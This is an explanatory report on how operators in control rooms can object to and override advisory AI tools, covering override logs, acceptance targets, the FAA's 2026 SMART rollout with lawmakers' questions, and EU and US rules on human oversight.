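Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared such critics with people who really disagreed. Groups with a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with an appointed critic. People who faced an appointed critic tended to think of further reasons for what they already believed.

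An appointed critic can still be better than none. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions when they heard a devil's advocate than when they heard only an expert's recommendation. Most of this research was on students or managers with time to talk, and Nemeth measured how inventive groups were, not whether they caught a dangerous error.

In a control room, the best critic is probably a colleague who has worked on the same problem without seeing the advice, since that person may actually disagree with it. If the colleague agrees, a supervisor can still ask what would have to be true for the advice to be wrong, and have someone check whether it is true.

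### Objecting after the shift

Some disagreements are about the aid itself. A grid operator might notice that a tool keeps recommending plans with thin margins in hot weather. Pointing this out once during a shift won't change the tool, so the operator needs somewhere to report the problem.

Staff at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, can formally disagree with a decision through a procedure called the differing professional opinion. An employee sets out the disagreement in writing, and a panel that was not involved in the original decision reviews it. The employee can suggest people for the panel. After the review, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal.

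The procedure guarantees an answer, but it can be slow. In July 2013, the NRC inspector Michael Peck argued that the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California should shut down until its owner had shown that the plant could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The NRC rejected his final appeal in September 2014, and the plant kept running throughout. Fourteen months may be acceptable for a dispute about whether an aid's safety margins are right, but it is far too long for a dispute about what to do next with a reactor.

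The NRC expects companies that run nuclear plants to maintain what it calls a safety-conscious work environment, in which employees raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Federal rules forbid companies to punish workers for raising them. In 1996, after workers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut had complained of retaliation, the NRC ordered the owner to bring in outsiders to oversee how the plant handled employees' concerns. Such rules mostly work after the harm is done, because someone has to show that a bad appraisal or a lost promotion was a punishment. They also cannot stop colleagues from avoiding a person they consider difficult.

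Protected reporting makes it less risky to admit a mistake. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots, controllers and others, and removed the names from them. The FAA, which employs most of the country's controllers, generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the person reports them promptly.

Until 2001, Danish controllers could be punished for errors they reported, and they filed about 15 reports a year. A new law then made their reports confidential and protected them from penalties, and they filed more than 900 in the following year, according to Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the obligation may explain some of the increase. More reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents, and because people choose what to report, the totals don't measure how often mistakes occur.

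A reporting system for advisory aids should let operators report when they followed bad advice and nothing happened, and when they wanted to object but did not, because a normal incident system would miss both.

### What override logs can teach

An override log records each time an operator rejects or changes a recommendation. If it also records the reason, as Flyways does for airline dispatchers, it can show where the aid is weak. The best example comes from hospital software. Karen Nanji and colleagues examined more than 157,000 medication alerts in 2014 and found that doctors had overridden just over half. They judged 53 per cent of a sample of these overrides appropriate. The figure was 92 per cent for allergy alerts, which suggests that the software was raising too many false alarms. It was only 12 per cent for alerts about doses for patients with weak kidneys, which suggests that the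 doctors should have followed those alerts.

A total would have hidden both problems. The review also took experts' time, and nobody learns from a log that isn't reviewed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes overseeing single outputs in real time from overseeing the system as a whole, which can lead to retraining or redesigning it. Operators oversee the single outputs, and a good log lets someone else use what they have noticed to oversee the system.

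If the same log contains only overrides, reviewers will find every wrong override but miss the cases in which someone wrongly followed the aid. As the formula shows, that alone makes operators more reluctant to object. Reviewers should therefore also examine a random sample of accepted recommendations. They should grade each decision on what the operator could have known at the time.

It helps to keep the people who learn from the log separate from those who decide pay and promotion. Managers rarely need operators' names to find out how well the aid is working. But the log can't be completely secret, and shouldn't be, because investigators need it after an accident and a manager has to know if someone rejects advice recklessly.

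### What acceptance targets do

A target for how often operators accept advice can lead them to accept more wrong advice. Managers may want such a target, especially if they have promised savings from the aid. In the earlier example, operators reject 454 of 10,000 recommendations and so catch 160 of the 200 wrong ones. A 98 per cent acceptance target allows them only 200 rejections. If they remain as good at telling right advice from wrong but become more reluctant to object, they will catch about 124 of the wrong recommendations and accept the other 76, up from 40. The acceptance rate will rise, but nobody will see the extra errors unless someone checks the accepted advice.

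In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT reported on NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the health insurer UnitedHealth that managed the care of older patients after they left hospital. Managers told staff to keep stays in rehabilitation within 3 per cent of the length that an algorithm predicted, and later within 1 per cent. Former employees said that those who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. The company denied using the algorithm to decide what it would cover. The pressure would work in the same way on a grid operator whose bonus depended on accepting a tool's plans, although NaviHealth's staff were not running a safety-critical system in real time.

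A target for overrides would be no better, because operators would reject good advice to meet it. If managers need numbers, they can review a sample of recommendations and measure the share of wrong ones that operators caught and the share of right ones that they rejected.

### SMART, from Washington to the whole country

A large test of these arrangements began in the United States on 21 September 2026, when the FAA started using a planning tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) for flights at the three main airports around Washington. Air Space Intelligence, the company behind Flyways, makes SMART.

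The FAA's *Modern Skies* (2026), which announced the contract, describes SMART as a way to prevent congestion by coordinating schedules and routes before aircraft depart. The system combines some 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where there will be too much traffic. The agency's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, calls it a "planning layer" and says controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. A bad recommendation is therefore unlikely to put two aircraft on a collision course unnoticed, but it could send too many flights into one sector or towards a storm, and controllers would have to cope with the result.

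*FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) describes how FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes them to the facilities concerned. Local managers there decide whether to act on them.

Several people in this chain can stop a bad recommendation, which is a safeguard, but each may assume that someone else has checked it. By the time it reaches a local manager, specialists and the command centre have both passed it on, so refusing it means disagreeing with colleagues as well as with software. The controller who will handle the traffic is last in the chain. Some accounts, including Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), which reposts a report from Ars Technica, obscure this by saying that local controllers decide whether to accept the advice.

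### What the lawmakers asked

On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress, led by April McClain Delaney of Maryland, asked the FAA to pause SMART. They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation and knew of no effort to train staff in using it, as Shepardson (2026), in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, reported for Reuters. They had also heard from several sources that front-line staff had learned of the launch only days ahead, or not at all. Their letter warned of automation bias among overworked staff and asked for answers by 19 October. Its questions included these:

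- **Testing:** Did the FAA complete and sign a safety risk assessment, and did it skip or shorten any review to meet the launch date? How does SMART perform in severe weather, with poor data or during an outage?
- **Training:** What training did staff receive before the launch?
- **Overrides:** How much weight should controllers and traffic managers give the recommendations? Can they override one after local leaders have accepted it, and how?
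- **Logging:** Does the FAA record whether staff accepted or overrode each recommendation, and does anyone evaluate the record?
- **Evaluation:** What data will the FAA collect in the planned 90-day evaluation, who will judge it, and what result would justify a wider launch?

The question about overriding a recommendation that local leaders have accepted matters most for dissent, because it concerns whether the person who has to work the traffic can refuse.

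### The replies

The FAA had tried to reassure one critic, Don Beyer, a congressman from Virginia. Beyer said that a conversation with the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, had eased some of his worries, according to Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*. He still signed the letter a week later.

*Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports the agency's general position that SMART only makes recommendations and that its staff have the authority to decide whether to use them. That establishes who may refuse a recommendation, but not how they would do so or what would happen to them afterwards. No detailed reply to the letter appears to have been public by early December.

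In June, Air Space Intelligence's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, described the technology as commercially proven. On 1 October, still before the lawmakers' questions, he responded to public anxiety about AI in a radio interview, Rose's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026). Commercial use of Flyways is relevant evidence, but an airline dispatcher who accepts a suggestion reroutes that airline's own flight, while SMART's advice can affect everyone in a region.

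The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation" of SMART, the FAA's AI system (Daleo, 2026, *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*). The union has not treated the tool as a replacement for its members. Its president, Nick Daniels, described SMART as preplanning and said humans would continue to separate aircraft. Still, by leaving the union out, the FAA lost an early source of objections from people who know the work and have some protection when they complain.

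### Fifty days of ninety

On 10 November, the FAA announced that it would use SMART in the airspace of all 22 en route centres. It had already added centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami. The announcement came only 50 days into a planned 90-day evaluation, which would have run until about 20 December. The FAA called the first rollout successful, but Ryan (2026) pointed out in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the agency's statement did not address the questions about testing and training.

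The agency did report that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, fewer than four a day. On average, each of them saved 10 minutes and used almost 80 gallons less fuel. The figures don't show how many recommendations staff refused, how many of those refusals were right, or what happened to other flights in the same airspace. Even if all 180 reroutes went perfectly, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.7 per cent by the rule of three. The FAA has not said what evidence it required. It may reasonably accept weaker evidence than it would for a tool that separates aircraft, because a faulty reroute would usually cause delay and extra work rather than danger.

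Criticism continued after the extension. In *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*, Ryan (2026) reported on 24 November that House Democrats had again asked for details of testing, training and oversight. BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026) reports that they have also asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the rollout. An audit could show whether staff are overriding SMART and what happens when they do.

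### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit legal right to overrule a machine. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and interpret their output. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse what the system recommends, and to stop it. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep its logs for at least six months.

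The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, water or heating, and AI that sorts emergency calls. Air traffic control mostly falls under separate aviation law. Article 14 does not apply there directly, though the EU has to take it into account when it writes new aviation rules on AI.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. This gives control rooms about another year to prepare.

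Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". An override button meets part of Article 14, but it does little for an operator who has ten seconds to decide or who expects trouble for pressing it. The Act requires that operators have the authority to override, but it does not protect them from blame if an honest override turns out to be wrong.

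In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which governs how federal agencies use AI and treats AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact" by default. Before using such a system, an agency must test it, assess its likely effects with an independent review, and train the people who will operate it. The agency must also provide for human oversight and keep monitoring the system. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems that fell short. They can decide in writing that a particular use is not high-impact, or waive a requirement.

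SMART went into service more than five months after that deadline. The lawmakers asked the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, whether it had classed SMART as high-impact. They also requested either the records of the required steps or the written decision that those steps did not apply. Neither appears to have been published.
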